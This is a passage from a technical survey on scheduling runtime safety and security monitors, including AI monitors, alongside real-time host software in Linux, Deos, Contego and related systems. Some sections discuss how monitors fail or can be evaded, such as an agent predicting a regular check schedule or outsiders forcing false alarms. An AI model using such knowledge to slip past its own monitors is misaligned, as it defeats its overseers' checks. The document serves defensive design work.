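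Linux can also send a signal when a program overruns its runtime. A developer could use that signal to start the host's fallback before the verdict deadline passes, as long as the code handling it does not have to wait for the monitor's next budget.

### Reclaiming unused bandwidth

In the documentation, "bandwidth" means the share Q/P. A Linux program can request bandwidth that others have reserved but do not need. The kernel then reduces the program's remaining budget more slowly while other reservations are inactive. This method is called GRUB (greedy reclamation of unused bandwidth).

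The documentation illustrates it with two tasks that each have 4 ms in every 8 ms. We can treat one as the host and the other as the monitor. The host runs first but stops at 2 ms to wait for something, and the monitor takes over. Linux cannot reassign the host's bandwidth yet, because the host might wake up and use its remaining 2 ms before its deadline at 8 ms.

At 4 ms, the host's remaining budget equals its share of the time left before that deadline. If the host wakes later than this, the arrival rule will give it a new budget and a new deadline, so its old bandwidth is free. After 4 ms, Linux deducts only half a millisecond from the monitor's budget for each millisecond it runs. The monitor therefore runs until 8 ms and receives 6 ms of processor time instead of 4.

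Reclaiming speeds up checks when the host is less active, without weakening the host's guarantee. But as with dynamic slack, designers cannot count on the extra time when they calculate the monitor's longest response time. On ARM processors, Linux can instead use inactive bandwidth to save energy by lowering the processor's frequency as far as the deadlines allow. If changing the frequency takes about as long as a reservation period, the documentation recommends a fixed frequency, which leads to fewer missed deadlines.

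### The server that protects ordinary tasks

Most programs on a Linux machine are ordinary tasks with no deadline or real-time priority. A real-time program that never pauses can keep them off the processor indefinitely. According to the Phoronix article *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF*, the kernel has included deadline servers since version 6.12 to prevent this. Zijlstra, who wrote the original patch, describes the server as a container for ordinary tasks.

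The first design disturbed real-time programs even when the processor had time to spare. *SCHED_DEADLINE server infrastructure* (Bristot de Oliveira, 2024) measured how late a real-time test thread started while the machine compiled a kernel in the background. The longest delay was 0.13 ms without the server and 61 ms with it, because ordinary tasks went ahead of the real-time thread as soon as they woke up. The solution was to delay the server until its deadline minus its runtime, the latest it could start and still deliver its full budget. On the four cores with this change, the longest delay fell to 0.08 ms.

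The server's default budget is 50 ms in every second, according to a proposed update to the kernel's documentation (Andriaccio, 2026). A monitor that runs as an ordinary program can therefore wait 950 ms before the server starts, and it shares the 50 ms with every other ordinary task on the core. The server prevents starvation but is far too slow for most verdict deadlines.

The protection also depends on a task's scheduling class. Linux can load custom schedulers through a class called sched_ext, but the first server did not cover tasks in that class. *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks* (Righi, 2026) shows a sched_ext task stuck for five seconds behind a program that draws the desktop, and proposes a second server for the class. A monitor with a verdict deadline needs its own reservation in SCHED_DEADLINE.

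### How late a verdict can be

A monitor may consist of several checks and have its own scheduler for them. In hierarchical scheduling, the system's scheduler decides when the server runs, and a second scheduler inside the server divides that time among the checks. *Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Framework with Periodic Model* (Shin and Lee, 2008) shows how to analyse the inner level without knowing anything about the rest of the system. Its periodic resource model assumes only that the server supplies Q units of processor time somewhere in every period of length P.

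The worst moment for a check to arrive is just after the server has delivered its budget at the very start of a period. The next budget may come at the very end of the following period, so the longest gap without service is 2(P − Q). From then on, the server supplies time at an average rate of Q/P. In any interval of length t that is at least as long as the gap, the check receives at least

$$\frac{Q}{P}\,\bigl(t - 2(P - Q)\bigr)$$

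This straight line is slightly pessimistic, because the real supply comes in steps. Shin and Lee also give an exact formula for the steps.

If a server has Q = 2 ms and P = 10 ms, its longest gap in service is 16 ms. In the worst case, a 6 ms check runs from 16 to 18, 26 to 28 and 36 to 38 ms after it arrives, so it finishes within 38 ms. The straight-line bound gives 46 ms. Both are within a verdict deadline of 50 ms after arrival.

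Now suppose the same check needs 13 ms, perhaps because the monitor is a neural network and the input is unusually long. It uses six full budgets, the last of which ends at 68 ms, and finishes at 77 ms, well after the verdict was due. The host still loses at most 2 ms in every 10 and meets every deadline. A server thus protects the host from a monitor that overruns, but it can guarantee a verdict on time only if the monitor's running time has a known bound, which here would have to be 8 ms or less.

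These figures assume that no earlier check is still in the queue. If a check arrives every 50 ms and needs 6 ms, the monitor needs 12% of the processor and keeps up, because the server provides 20%. If every check needs 13 ms, the monitor needs 26%, which is more than the server provides. The queue then grows while the long checks continue, and each verdict is delayed more than the one before.

The 38 ms bound also relies on throttling. Under Abeni and Buttazzo's original rules, a check can inherit a distant deadline from an earlier one that ran ahead in idle time, as happened with the 2 ms check that took 42 ms. *Dynamic priority servers* gives a formula for a check that starts with a fresh budget, which produces lower limits of 30 and 69 ms.

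### Choosing a budget and a period

Designers can reserve the same share of the processor in small or large pieces. The first three reservations in this table each take 20% of the processor, and the last takes 32.5%.

| Budget and period | Longest gap | 6 ms check | 13 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms in every 5 | 8 ms | 34 ms | 69 ms |
| 2 ms in every 10 | 16 ms | 38 ms | 77 ms |
| 6 ms in every 30 | 48 ms | 54 ms | 109 ms |
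| 3.25 ms in every 10 | 13.5 ms | 26.25 ms | 46.75 ms |

Shorter periods help only up to a point. With a 20% share, a 13 ms check takes at least 65 ms, however short the period. Meeting the 50 ms deadline requires a larger share. With a 10 ms period, the smallest budget that works is 3.25 ms, which reserves almost a third of the processor for a check that usually needs 6 ms. Reclaiming lets other deadline programs use the surplus at run time, but all of it still counts in the admission test.

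Very short periods also waste time switching between tasks. *Dynamic priority servers* subtracts the switching time from each budget and derives a formula for the period that minimises an upper estimate of the average response time. For checks that average 10 ms on a 25% share, with 0.2 ms per switch, the formula gives a period of about 7.3 ms.

A server's period can matter more than its share of the processor. Lelli (2026) described a demonstration on the Linux kernel mailing list with tasks that ran every millisecond. The tasks missed about 10% of their deadlines when the server had 60% of the processor and a 10 ms period, but none when it had 30% and a 2 ms period. Lelli suggested a server period of at most twice the shortest task period.

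That rule is a starting point for tuning and does not guarantee a verdict. The 2 ms server has a budget of 0.6 ms, so throttling can last 1.4 ms, longer than the tasks' 1 ms period. In the same exchange, Abeni pointed out that, strictly, P − Q should equal the task's period minus its WCET, and that deadline misses appear only if other deadline work competes for the processor. A monitor that passes every test on a lightly loaded machine could therefore still deliver late verdicts when such work is running.

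If the monitor runs several checks, the scheduler inside the server also affects how much time the server must reserve for them. Shin and Lee give an example with one task that needs 7 units of time in every 50 and another that needs 9 in every 75, which together use 26% of a processor. With a server period of 10, a budget of 2.8 is enough if the inner scheduler runs the task with the earliest deadline first. If it uses rate-monotonic priorities, the budget has to be 3.5.

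Linux may soon support this arrangement directly. *Hierarchical Constant Bandwidth Server* (Andriaccio, 2026) proposes a version in which the deadline scheduler chooses a group of programs and fixed priorities determine which program in the group runs. The Linux patches were still a request for comments in June 2026.

### Reserved time and spare time compared

Slack stealing can finish a monitor's check earlier than a server would. Buttazzo describes a host with one task that needs 1 ms in every 4 and another that needs 2 ms in every 5. A standard test allows a server at most 14% of this processor, so a server with a 1 ms budget needs a period of at least 7 ms. That is longer than either host task's period, so the rate-monotonic rule would give the server lower priority than both tasks. A 3 ms check that arrives at 8 ms would then finish at 15 ms, the same time as if it ran in the background.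 A slack stealer would finish it at 11 ms by delaying both host tasks without making either late.

A server protects the monitor's reserved time even when the host changes. Suppose the host reserves 75% of a core in SCHED_DEADLINE and the monitor reserves 19%. If a software update raises the host's needs to 80%, Linux refuses the larger reservation, and the developers find out when they install the update. Slack stealing would not give them this warning.

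Slack stealing and reservations both protect the host from a check that runs too long, but they differ when the host overruns. With slack stealing, an overrun can make the host late and use up the monitor's slack. If the host and the monitor each have a reservation, the kernel throttles the host when it exceeds its budget, and the monitor keeps its share. But throttling can make the host miss a deadline it would otherwise have met, so the host's budget has to cover its actual worst-case execution time.

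If the monitor's running time has a bound, designers can use that bound with the server's budget Q and period P to calculate the latest time a verdict can arrive, without knowing the host's schedule. Contego's security server reserves time for intrusion checks. Budgets are harder to enforce on a graphics processor, which often lacks preemption.

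## Slack scheduling in the Deos avionics operating system

Deos is an operating system for aircraft computers. Its scheduler runs threads, each of which has a fixed budget of processor time, and some threads can also use slack. Honeywell developed Deos, and DDC-I now sells it. According to DDC-I's product page, Deos runs flight controls, engine management and cockpit displays. It passed its first audit at Level A, the strictest assurance level for aircraft software, in 1998.

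### Budgets and the slack account

Aircraft makers save weight, power and money by running several applications on one computer, including some that are much more critical than others. Deos keeps them apart with time partitioning, so no thread can reduce the processor time guaranteed to another. Cofer and Rangarajan (2003) describe the mechanism in *Event-Triggered Environments for Verification of Real-Time Systems*. Each application gets a share of the processor at startup and divides it among its threads, whose priorities follow the rate-monotonic rule. A thread that uses up its budget must stop until its next period, when Deos notifies it of the overrun so it can recover. Every period is a whole multiple of the next shorter one, which lets designers allocate nearly all of the processor's time.

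The budgets have to cover worst cases, so threads leave much of their time unused. DDC-I describes systems whose processors are busy only half the time on average, even though there is no time left to allocate.

Deos collects spare time in a shared account. The pattern of periods repeats every cycle, and at the start of each cycle the account holds all the time that the designers did not allocate. When a thread finishes early, Deos adds the rest of its budget to the account. Only threads that the designers have named as slack requesters can draw on the account, and each must use its own budget first. *Memory Partitioning and Slack Scheduling Boost Performance in Safety-Critical Applications* (Rose, 2014) gives an example in which the account starts with 5 ms. A thread with a budget of 0.6 ms finishes after 0.4 ms, which raises the account to 5.2 ms. The next thread is a slack requester with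 a budget of 0.2 ms. After using its budget, it can run for up to 5.2 ms more, and any time it doesn't use goes back into the account.

A requester cannot always use all the available slack at once, because other threads have deadlines. Honeywell's *Methods and apparatus for sharing slack in a time-partitioned system*, a patent that builds on Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel's algorithm, gives an example with three host tasks that need 1 ms in every 5, 2 ms in every 10 and 8 ms in every 30. That leaves 10 ms of slack in every 30. A requester with the highest priority can run from 0 to 4 ms, from 5 to 7 ms and from 10 to 14 ms, which uses all the slack. A check that arrives at 14 ms then cannot start until 30 ms unless a host task finishes early.

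Because the periods are multiples of each other, the slack table needs only one entry per period length, instead of the hundreds or thousands that Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel's table can require. The smaller table matters in Deos because threads can start and stop while the system runs, and each change alters the slack.

Deos gives slack to the highest-priority requester first. The patent describes slack as "best effort", meaning that a higher-priority requester can usually take slack that the scheduler has already granted to another thread. Rose adds that Deos does not guarantee a fair division. Under the rate-monotonic rule, a monitor with a long period would be among the last to get slack.

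### What designers run on slack

DDC-I's main example is its own network software, which used to take more than half of all budgeted processor time. According to the company, moving this software to slack cut its budgeted time by 80% and increased its performance by 300%. The software still has a small budget because every Deos thread needs enough for one context switch, the change from one thread to another. DDC-I had already published these figures in 2008, without saying how it measured performance or what else was running. The figures suggest that slack was plentiful in that system, but they don't bound the longest delay, and a monitor with a verdict deadline would need that bound.

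Rose describes a more cautious arrangement for an aircraft's moving map. A safety analysis found that the map had to update 10 times a second, because slower, jerky movement could tire pilots' eyes. The designers budgeted enough time for that rate and let the map's thread request slack for more updates. The map then updated at least 20 times a second almost always.

A safety monitor could likewise have a budget for a simple check of every output and run a larger neural network on slack. Only the simple check would be guaranteed to return a verdict in time, so it would have to be good enough on its own.

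### A self-test supervised by a budgeted thread

Aircraft computers test themselves for faults while they operate. DDC-I suggests running this self-test in a low-priority thread that relies almost entirely on slack. A high-priority thread with a fixed budget checks that the test completes often enough, so it detects the shortfall if slack runs out. Designers reserve only the short time this supervising thread needs, instead of the self-test's worst-case time.

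The arrangement suits a self-test because many hardware faults persist. A test that runs late will still find a permanently damaged memory cell. A monitor that checks a host's outputs has less time, because each output can do harm as soon as the host acts on it.

Suppose the three host tasks in the patent's example share a processor with a neural-network monitor that runs on slack. The monitor checks one output every 30 ms, and each check takes 6 ms. The supervising thread wakes every 300 ms, when ten checks should have finished, and raises an alarm if it counts fewer than eight. This can detect a crashed monitor, loss of slack to other threads, or unusual inputs that make checks much longer. The supervising thread needs only a counter, so its own WCET is short and easy to bound.

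Even a complete stop can go unnoticed at first. If the monitor finishes its eighth check at 240 ms and then crashes, the count at 300 ms is still acceptable, so the alarm doesn't come until 600 ms, after 360 ms without a verdict.

Counting completed checks also fails to detect late verdicts. Suppose a higher-priority requester takes 5 ms of slack every 30 ms, and the host tasks always need their full WCET. The monitor then gets 5 ms per cycle instead of the 6 ms it needs, so it finishes a check every 36 ms on average while a new output arrives every 30 ms. It still completes at least eight checks in every 300 ms, so the supervising thread never raises an alarm. But the queue grows, and after a minute each verdict is for an output about ten seconds old.

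To catch late verdicts, the monitor could label each verdict with the output it refers to. The supervising thread would then have to wake at every verdict deadline and start a fallback if the matching verdict was missing. This thread would need a larger budget to run that often, and every shortage of slack would trigger the fallback, even when the output was harmless.

Wrong verdicts are harder to detect. A monitor that calls every output safe will pass both the count and the deadline check. The supervising thread could sometimes send the monitor an example with a known answer, which would expose a monitor that had stopped working properly but not one that handles the test examples correctly and misjudges an unfamiliar input.

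Rose classes the built-in test as non-critical software, which needs the lowest level of assurance. Designers could not class an AI monitor as non-critical if the system's safety depended on its verdicts. The supervising thread can show that the monitor is running, but designers would need other evidence that its verdicts are correct.

### An error in the scheduler

The supervising thread can do its job only if the scheduler gives it its budget. Penix, Visser and colleagues (2004) studied an error that could deny a thread its budget in *Verifying Time Partitioning in the DEOS Scheduling Kernel*. Honeywell's engineers had found the error by inspecting the code, after extensive testing missed it. They then gave a team at NASA the relevant part of the program to see whether a model checker could find the error too. According to *Model Checking Programs*, Honeywell did not tell the team what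 the error was.

The team used a model checker called Spin, which explores the possible sequences of events in a model of a system and looks for any that violate a stated rule. They translated 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 lines of the Deos kernel from C++ into Spin's input language, almost statement by statement. They also had to model the threads, the clock and the timer, and the first version of the clock and timer model took about two months of work.

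They tested an indirect rule based on Deos's idle thread, which runs only when no other thread can. If the budgets add up to less than the whole processor, the idle thread should run at least once in every longest period. If it does not, some thread must have received more time than it should.

Spin found a violation with three threads. If the times are in milliseconds, the main thread has a budget of 5 ms in every 20, and threads 1 and 2 each have 20 ms in every 60. Thread 1 runs for 15 ms and then deletes itself. Deos immediately returns thread 1's budget to the main thread, which then has 12 ms in every 20.

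| Interval | Main thread | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20–40 ms | 12 | – | 8 |
| 40–60 ms | 12 | – | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 15 | 16 |

Thread 2 receives 16 ms instead of 20 because Deos gave the main thread time that thread 1 had already used. In Honeywell's patent, a deleted thread's budget becomes available to other threads only at the start of the deleted thread's next period. Under that rule, thread 2 would have received its full 20 ms, with 10 ms left over.

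If thread 2 were a monitor that needed its whole budget for one check, its verdict would be late, even though the budgets passed the admission test. The error appears only when a thread deletes itself after using part of its budget, which helps explain why ordinary tests missed it. Aviation rules require very thorough tests of the program's logic, but those tests cannot cover every order in which threads might start, stop and interrupt each other.

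### How far to trust a verified scheduler

Spin found the error in a model that was too large to search completely, and an attempt at a full search ran out of memory at 4 GB. The team made a full search possible by replacing a counter that increased every period with one that alternated between 0 and 1. This was enough because the scheduler used the counter only to tell whether a thread had already run in the current period. With this change, Spin searched every state of the corrected model in about three seconds and found no violation.

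The model also simplified time by assuming that a thread that stopped early had used none, half or all of the time available. The errors that Spin found in this model were therefore real, but Penix and colleagues acknowledge that finding no errors does not fully guarantee that none exist.

A Honeywell developer who had never used Spin added the slack-scheduling code to the model within a day, and the first run found an error in that code too. The developer had translated a slightly outdated version, which still contained an error that Honeywell had discovered the week before. Honeywell had taken three days to work out what was wrong, whereas Spin produced a sequence of events that the developer could replay.

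Cofer and Rangarajan later extended the model to cover interrupts and slack scheduling. They directly tested the guarantee that, by the end of each period, every thread has either finished voluntarily or used its whole budget. The guarantee held in many configurations, but Spin could check only one at a time. *Feature-based decomposition of inductive proofs applied to real-time avionics software* (Ha, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2004) then extended the result to arbitrary configurations using a theorem prover, which checks the steps of a mathematical proof. *Compositional Virtual Timelines* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gave computer-checked proofs that partitions remain isolated in time under a scheduler based on earliest deadlines.

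Sharing slack carries a risk that proofs about the scheduler do not remove. Honeywell warns that a hardware fault could corrupt the shared slack records and let an error spread from one partition to another. Separate records for each partition could contain such errors better, but would prevent the partitions from sharing slack.

The theory used to set the budgets can also be wrong. *Prosa*, a paper that argues for computer-checked timing analysis, describes an error in the standard response-time calculation for the CAN bus, a network that connects controllers in vehicles. Researchers found the error more than a decade after the calculation was first published, when commercial tools were already using it.

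## Contego and intrusion detectors on a drone's computer

Deos lets designers plan with budgets and slack, but owners of control systems already in service often cannot change the host tasks. Since 2016, Monowar Hasan, Sibin Mohan, Rodolfo Pellizzoni and Rakesh Bobba have worked on adding security checks to such systems without changing those tasks. In their main design, Contego, the checks run in a server that normally has the lowest priority on the processor but can move to a higher priority when a check finds something suspicious.

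### A server in the background

*Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2016) puts security checks in a server that has lower priority than every host task. Any host task can interrupt the server, so the checks cannot make a host task miss its deadline. The main example is Tripwire, an open-source program that records the state of important files and later compares the files with that record.

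Designers give each check a desired period and a maximum period, beyond which the check would come too rarely to be effective. The method then looks for the shortest periods that fit. It scores each one by its tightness:

$$\eta = \frac{T_{\text{desired}}}{T_{\text{achieved}}}$$

A check that should run every second but runs every two seconds has a tightness of 0.5. The method weights each check's tightness by importance and maximises the total. With equal weights, tightnesses of 1 and 0.1 score higher than two of 0.5, so a high total can include a check that runs much less often than it should, limited only by its maximum period.

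Tightness measures how often a check runs, but as with any periodic monitor, detection can take a full period plus the check's response time. Here each run must finish before the next one starts, so detection takes at most two periods. With a maximum period of 10 seconds, that is 20 seconds, if the check's WCET is correct and the check recognises the change.

### Choosing the budget and period

The server's budget Q and period P must let it use its whole budget in every period despite interruptions from the host. They must also guarantee enough time for the checks, as calculated with a version of Shin and Lee's formula. Among the values that meet both conditions, the method picks those with the largest share Q/P. If there are none, it reports that the checks do not fit, so the designers learn this before the system runs.

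To solve the problem quickly, the method replaces some exact calculations with cautious ones. When it counts how often a host task can interrupt the server, it divides P by the task's period and adds one, instead of rounding up. Tasks A and B from the first section need 2 ms in every 8 and 5 ms in every 12. For a server period of 24 ms, the method counts four runs of A and three of B, or 23 ms, which leaves a budget of 1 ms. Only three runs of A and two of B can actually arrive in that time, so a budget of 8 ms would fit. The loss matters less for long periods. At 240 ms, the method allows a budget of 73 ms out of a possible 80.

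Hasan and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive search that used exact response times. The two gave similar results at low and medium loads, but on busy processors the search found room for checks that their method rejected. Their method took seconds, while the search took minutes to hours. Designers do this calculation once, before the system runs, so the longer search may be worthwhile for a busy system with a valuable monitor.

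### Promotion on suspicion

A server with the lowest priority is slow to finish its checks, so Contego, published in 2017, adds a second mode. In passive mode, the server keeps the lowest priority. When a check finds signs of an intrusion, Contego switches to active mode, in which the server can take priority over some of the host tasks and run a different, usually more thorough, set of checks. It returns to passive mode if it finds nothing for a set time, or once it has removed the intruder or raised an alarm.

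The designers decide which host tasks the server may never outrank. Contego then tries every priority that remains and chooses the one with the highest total tightness. A promoted server can delay the host tasks below it, so each of those tasks, with execution time C<sub>j</sub> and deadline D<sub>j</sub>, must pass a further test:

$$Q\left(1 + \frac{D_j}{P}\right) \le D_j - C_j - \sum_{h} C_h \left\lceil \frac{D_j}{T_h} \right\rceil$$

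The left side is the most time the server can take before the task's deadline. The right side is the time left after running the task itself and all higher-ranked host tasks that can arrive before the deadline. Suppose Contego promotes the server above B but keeps it below A. B's deadline is at 12 ms. B needs 5 ms and two runs of A need 4 ms, which leaves 3 ms for the server. With a server period of 24 ms, the test counts one and a half budgets in those 12 ms, so the budget can be at most 2 ms.

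Promotion doubles the server's budget from 1 ms to 2 ms. The server can deliver those 2 ms within 4 ms, whereas in passive mode it may need 8 ms to deliver 1 ms. Promotion also raises B's longest response time from 7 to 11 ms, which is still within its deadline.

Switching modes must also be safe. Hasan and colleagues argue that a switch to active mode cannot disrupt the host's tasks, because the passive server was not delaying them, and that the test above already accounts for any delay an active server could cause before switching back. This argument considers one switch at a time. If Contego left active mode and re-entered it with a fresh budget while B was waiting, the server could take 4 ms instead of 2, and B would miss its deadline, finishing at 13 ms. An implementation can prevent this by carrying the remaining budget over between switches.

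### Tests in simulation and on a drone controller

Hasan and colleagues tested Contego on 5,000 synthetic task sets. The host tasks had periods of 10 to 100 ms, and the checks had desired periods of 1 to 3 seconds. Active mode let the checks run more often at low and medium loads. It made almost no difference on the busiest processors, because little time was left for the checks at any priority.

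The paper reports checking periods within 18% of the desired ones. The 18% is probably a percentage of the gap between the desired period and the maximum, which is ten times as long, rather than of the desired period itself, because the accompanying graph uses that scale. A period 18% of the way across that gap is 2.6 times the desired one, so a check that should run every second might run every 2.6 seconds. The 2016 paper's figure of 20% seems to use a similar scale.

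To test on hardware, the researchers ported an open-source drone controller to a board with a 1 GHz ARM processor and a real-time version of Linux. The controller's three tasks chose the drone's course every second, sent control commands every 5 seconds and collected camera or radar data every 10 seconds. In passive mode, Tripwire scanned the system's executable files, and a second program, Bro, watched network traffic for anomalies. Active mode added scans of the system libraries and of the security programs' own files.

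In each trial, the researchers replayed a flood of failed logins and then injected code that altered files. Bro detected the flood and triggered active mode. Over 50 trials, Contego detected the attacks 27.29% faster on average than the 2016 design, which has no active mode.

The result supports promotion, but active mode changed the server's priority, the checking periods and the set of checks together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The researchers also chose attacks that the two programs could detect, to test the scheduling rather than the detectors. The host's control tasks also repeated slowly, and a controller that repeats every 10 ms would leave much less room for a promoted server than one that repeats every second.

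### Checks that move between cores

On a multicore processor, one core is often idle while another is busy. *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes HYDRA-C, which keeps each host task on one core but lets security checks move to any free core. The checks always run at the lowest priority, without a server.

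HYDRA-C first gives every check its maximum period and confirms that they all fit. Then, in order of priority, it shortens each check's period as far as it can without pushing a lower-priority check past its own maximum. An earlier design, HYDRA, shortened the highest-priority checks' periods without accounting for lower-priority checks, and fixed each check to one core.

The researchers compared HYDRA-C with HYDRA on a small rover with two active cores. The rover's host tasks steered it around obstacles and took pictures. Tripwire guarded the stored pictures, and a second check looked for malicious additions to the operating system's kernel. In 35 trials, HYDRA-C detected attacks 19.05% faster on average than HYDRA but required about 1.75 times as many context switches.

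The timing analysis assumes that moving a check to another core takes almost no time. This is reasonable for a scan that takes seconds, but a small neural network that runs for a few milliseconds could spend a noticeable part of that time reloading its parameters into the new core's cache.

### Control quality in place of deadlines

Some control tasks can finish later than usual without much harm. Contego-C, a version of Contego described in *Beyond Just Safety* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2022), makes use of this tolerance. It estimates each host task's control cost as αT + βΔ, where T is the task's period, Δ is its longest response time, and α and β depend on the machine under control. A check may run at a higher priority than a host task if the task's control cost stays below a threshold that the designers set.

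On a single-core rover, promoting the checks raised the camera task's response time by 13.60% on average. The rover averaged two pictures per 200-second trial both with and without promotion, which is too few to reveal a modest slowdown.

The thresholds in this test were very loose. Contego-C left the checks at the lowest priority until the researchers allowed each host task about 35 times its normal response time, and it ranked them above the camera task at 38 times. Under these thresholds, the camera task could have taken more than a minute to finish, although its period was 13.5 seconds. Each Tripwire scan took 3 to 4 seconds, and few tasks can wait that long.

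Contego-C also drops the server, which Hasan and colleagues call difficult to implement in practical systems. Without the server, no budget limits how long a promoted check can run, so a check that exceeds its WCET can make lower-priority host tasks late. A neural-network monitor with no reliable WCET bound should therefore not be promoted this way, though it could still run at the lowest priority.

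### Hosts that can miss a few deadlines

Banerjee and Hasan (2026), in *REPOSE*, object that checks which run only in spare time may never run on a busy system. Contego's admission test reveals this problem in advance but frees no extra time for the checks. REPOSE frees some by allowing host tasks to miss a limited number of deadlines, such as two in any 20 runs. Systems that can tolerate this are called weakly hard.

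REPOSE acts only after a separate detector flags a host task as a possible victim. It can then clear the memory the task used, run the task again, or both. Before acting, it checks whether every host task would still meet its deadline or has a permitted miss left. If no action fits, it only raises an alarm. On simulated systems at 80% utilisation, Banerjee and Hasan report an overhead of 0.06%, compared with 29% if the host may not miss any deadlines. The overhead is roughly the share of cases in which the security action would not fit.

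The analysis assumes that the detector is always right. One of the detectors suggested in the paper flags any task that runs longer than expected. If the host is a neural network whose running time varies, an unusual but harmless input could trigger this detector. REPOSE would then use one of the host's permitted misses on a false alarm, and an attacker could use up all the permitted misses by sending several such inputs.

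### False alarms and forced promotions

A false alarm in Contego does less harm, because the designers have already confirmed that the host meets its deadlines in active mode. But active mode keeps the processor busier and delays host tasks with lower priority than the server. A small neural network that screened ten outputs a second and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would trigger active mode about every 100 seconds. If each episode lasted 10 seconds, the system would spend about a tenth of its time in active mode with nothing wrong.

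An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, Bro's trigger was a large number of failed logins from one address, which anyone who can reach the login page can produce. This suggests that deliberate false alarms are more likely than Hasan and colleagues believe, since they assume the attacker would have to break in and stay undetected for a long time. An AI monitor that reads camera images or users' messages is just as exposed. Designers should assume that outsiders can switch on active mode at any time, and check that the host still works well enough when active mode never switches off.

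### Checks that cannot be interrupted

Some checks are unreliable if the host interrupts them. If a host task takes over when a check is halfway through the list of running programs, an intruder can alter an entry the check has already read. The check then resumes where it stopped and misses the change.

Hasan and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2016 and again for Contego. The server temporarily rises in priority above some or all of the host tasks and keeps running until the check is complete, even if its budget runs out. The extra time is deducted from its next budget.

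Repayment keeps the server's average share correct, but it doesn't help a host task that the overrun has already delayed. Suppose the server has 2 ms in every 24 and an uninterruptible check needs 4 ms. The server overruns by 2 ms and receives no budget in the next period, so it uses exactly its share over 48 ms. But if A and B arrive just as the check starts, B finishes at 13 ms and misses its deadline.

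The researchers acknowledge that designers would have to include the longest such check in the timing analysis, and that some host tasks might have to miss deadlines. A server that may overrun its budget no longer protects the host from a neural-network monitor with no reliable worst-case execution time.

Many AI monitors can avoid the problem by checking a private copy of an input or output. The host can then interrupt the check without letting anyone change the data being checked. The system must release the same copy that passed the check, or an attacker could swap the output afterwards.

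### From file scans to AI monitors

The checks in these experiments are long and infrequent. The table gives their measured running times on the two rovers, and the detection limit of two maximum periods.

| System | Check | Running time | Maximum period | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA-C | Stored pictures | 5.3 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| HYDRA-C | Kernel additions | 0.2 s | 10 s | 20 s |
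| Contego-C | Tripwire's own files | 3.9 s | 156 s | 311 s |
| Contego-C | System programs | 3.9 s | 116 s | 233 s |
| Contego-C | File system | 2.9 s | 157 s | 314 s |

Such limits can be acceptable for altered files because, like the hardware faults in the Deos self-test, they persist until a scan finds them. The closest equivalent for AI is checking a neural network's stored parameters for tampering. Tripwire could do this almost unchanged, although the network might act on the altered parameters for several minutes before Tripwire detected the change.

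Period adaptation does not suit a monitor that must approve every output, because the host determines how often outputs appear. If a robot's controller produces a command every 100 ms and the method can schedule a check only every 260 ms, more than 60% of the commands go unchecked. To check every command, the designers would have to set the monitor's maximum period equal to its desired period, so the method could not adjust it. The method could still choose the server's budget or report that the monitor does not fit in the schedule.

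Contego is better suited to a monitor that samples behaviour over time. Such a monitor might look for a gradual decline in a driving model's accuracy, or for signs that an AI agent is working towards something it was not asked to do. Contego could run a small model at intervals and a larger one when something looks suspicious. But if the schedule is regular, an intruder, or an agent that can observe the processor, can predict the next check. Hasan and colleagues suggest randomising the schedule, and warn that doing this carelessly can make host tasks late.

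Even for file scans, the running times are measurements, not proven bounds. The HYDRA-C rover kept adding pictures to the store that Tripwire guarded, so a later scan may have had more to read than the one the researchers timed. A neural network's running time can also depend on its input, which an attacker may be able to choose.

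## OP-DFI and checks paid for by unused worst-case time

Contego's scans are separate programs that run every few seconds. An attack that corrupts one value in a controller's memory can do damage within a single run of the host task, long before the next scan. To stop it, a check has to run inside the task, just before the task uses the value. These in-line checks can double or triple a task's running time. But most runs finish well within the WCET, and researchers have built systems that use the leftover time for checks.

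### Dropping checks when time is short

*Slack-aware opportunistic monitoring for real-time systems* (Lo, Ismail and colleagues, 2014) describes hardware that monitors a hard real-time task as it runs. If there is enough dynamic slack, the hardware runs the check. Otherwise, it performs a drop operation, which takes one clock cycle and keeps pace with the task. The task's worst-case execution time (WCET) stays the same.

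Dropping a check can make later checks wrong, because they often rely on records that the monitor keeps as it runs. For example, a monitor might record which memory locations the program has initialised and raise an alarm if the program reads any other location. If the monitor skips the update when the program first writes to a location, the next read of that location sets off a false alarm.

To prevent this, the drop operation can mark the location as unknown, and the monitor can skip any check that depends on an unknown record. Anything the program computes from an unknown value must also be marked unknown. Keeping track of these marks requires hardware like the engine in Lo, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Run-time monitoring with adjustable overhead using dataflow-guided filtering*, which follows how data moves through a program so that a monitor can do only part of its work.

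One dropped update can therefore disable many later checks, so the monitor in effect fails open and lets through any attack that one of those checks was needed to catch.

Lo and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor in 2014 and found no timing violations and no false alarms. On average, the monitors carried out between 15% and 66% of their checks, depending on the kind of monitor, and between 62% and 86% when they ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Special hardware helps but is not essential. *Static slack-based instrumentation of programs* (2015) applies a similar rule to code that traces what a program does, and reports 57% coverage in software and 80% with hardware support, compared with 3% for earlier work.

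### How much of the worst case goes unused

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunistic Data Flow Integrity for Real-time Cyber-physical Systems*, measured how much time such checks could use. They recorded 16 tasks on eight platforms for drones, autonomous vehicles and robots, most of them over a million runs. The average running time was 13.9% of the WCET, ranging from 1.7% for a humanoid robot's head control to 39% for a small wheeled robot's planner. For 12 of the 16 tasks, the WCET was more than five times the average. The path planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system, averaged 90 ms against a WCET of 2.7 seconds.

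Some of this gap comes from the way the WCET was calculated. A commercial tool measured how long each short block of code took, then added up the times along the longest path through the program. That path may combine choices that never occur together, which would make the WCET too high. Designers reserve the time anyway, so a monitor can use it. But the block times are only measurements, so a block could take longer than it did in any test. If the WCET is too low, a monitor that relies on it could use time the host needs.

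### What a data-flow check costs

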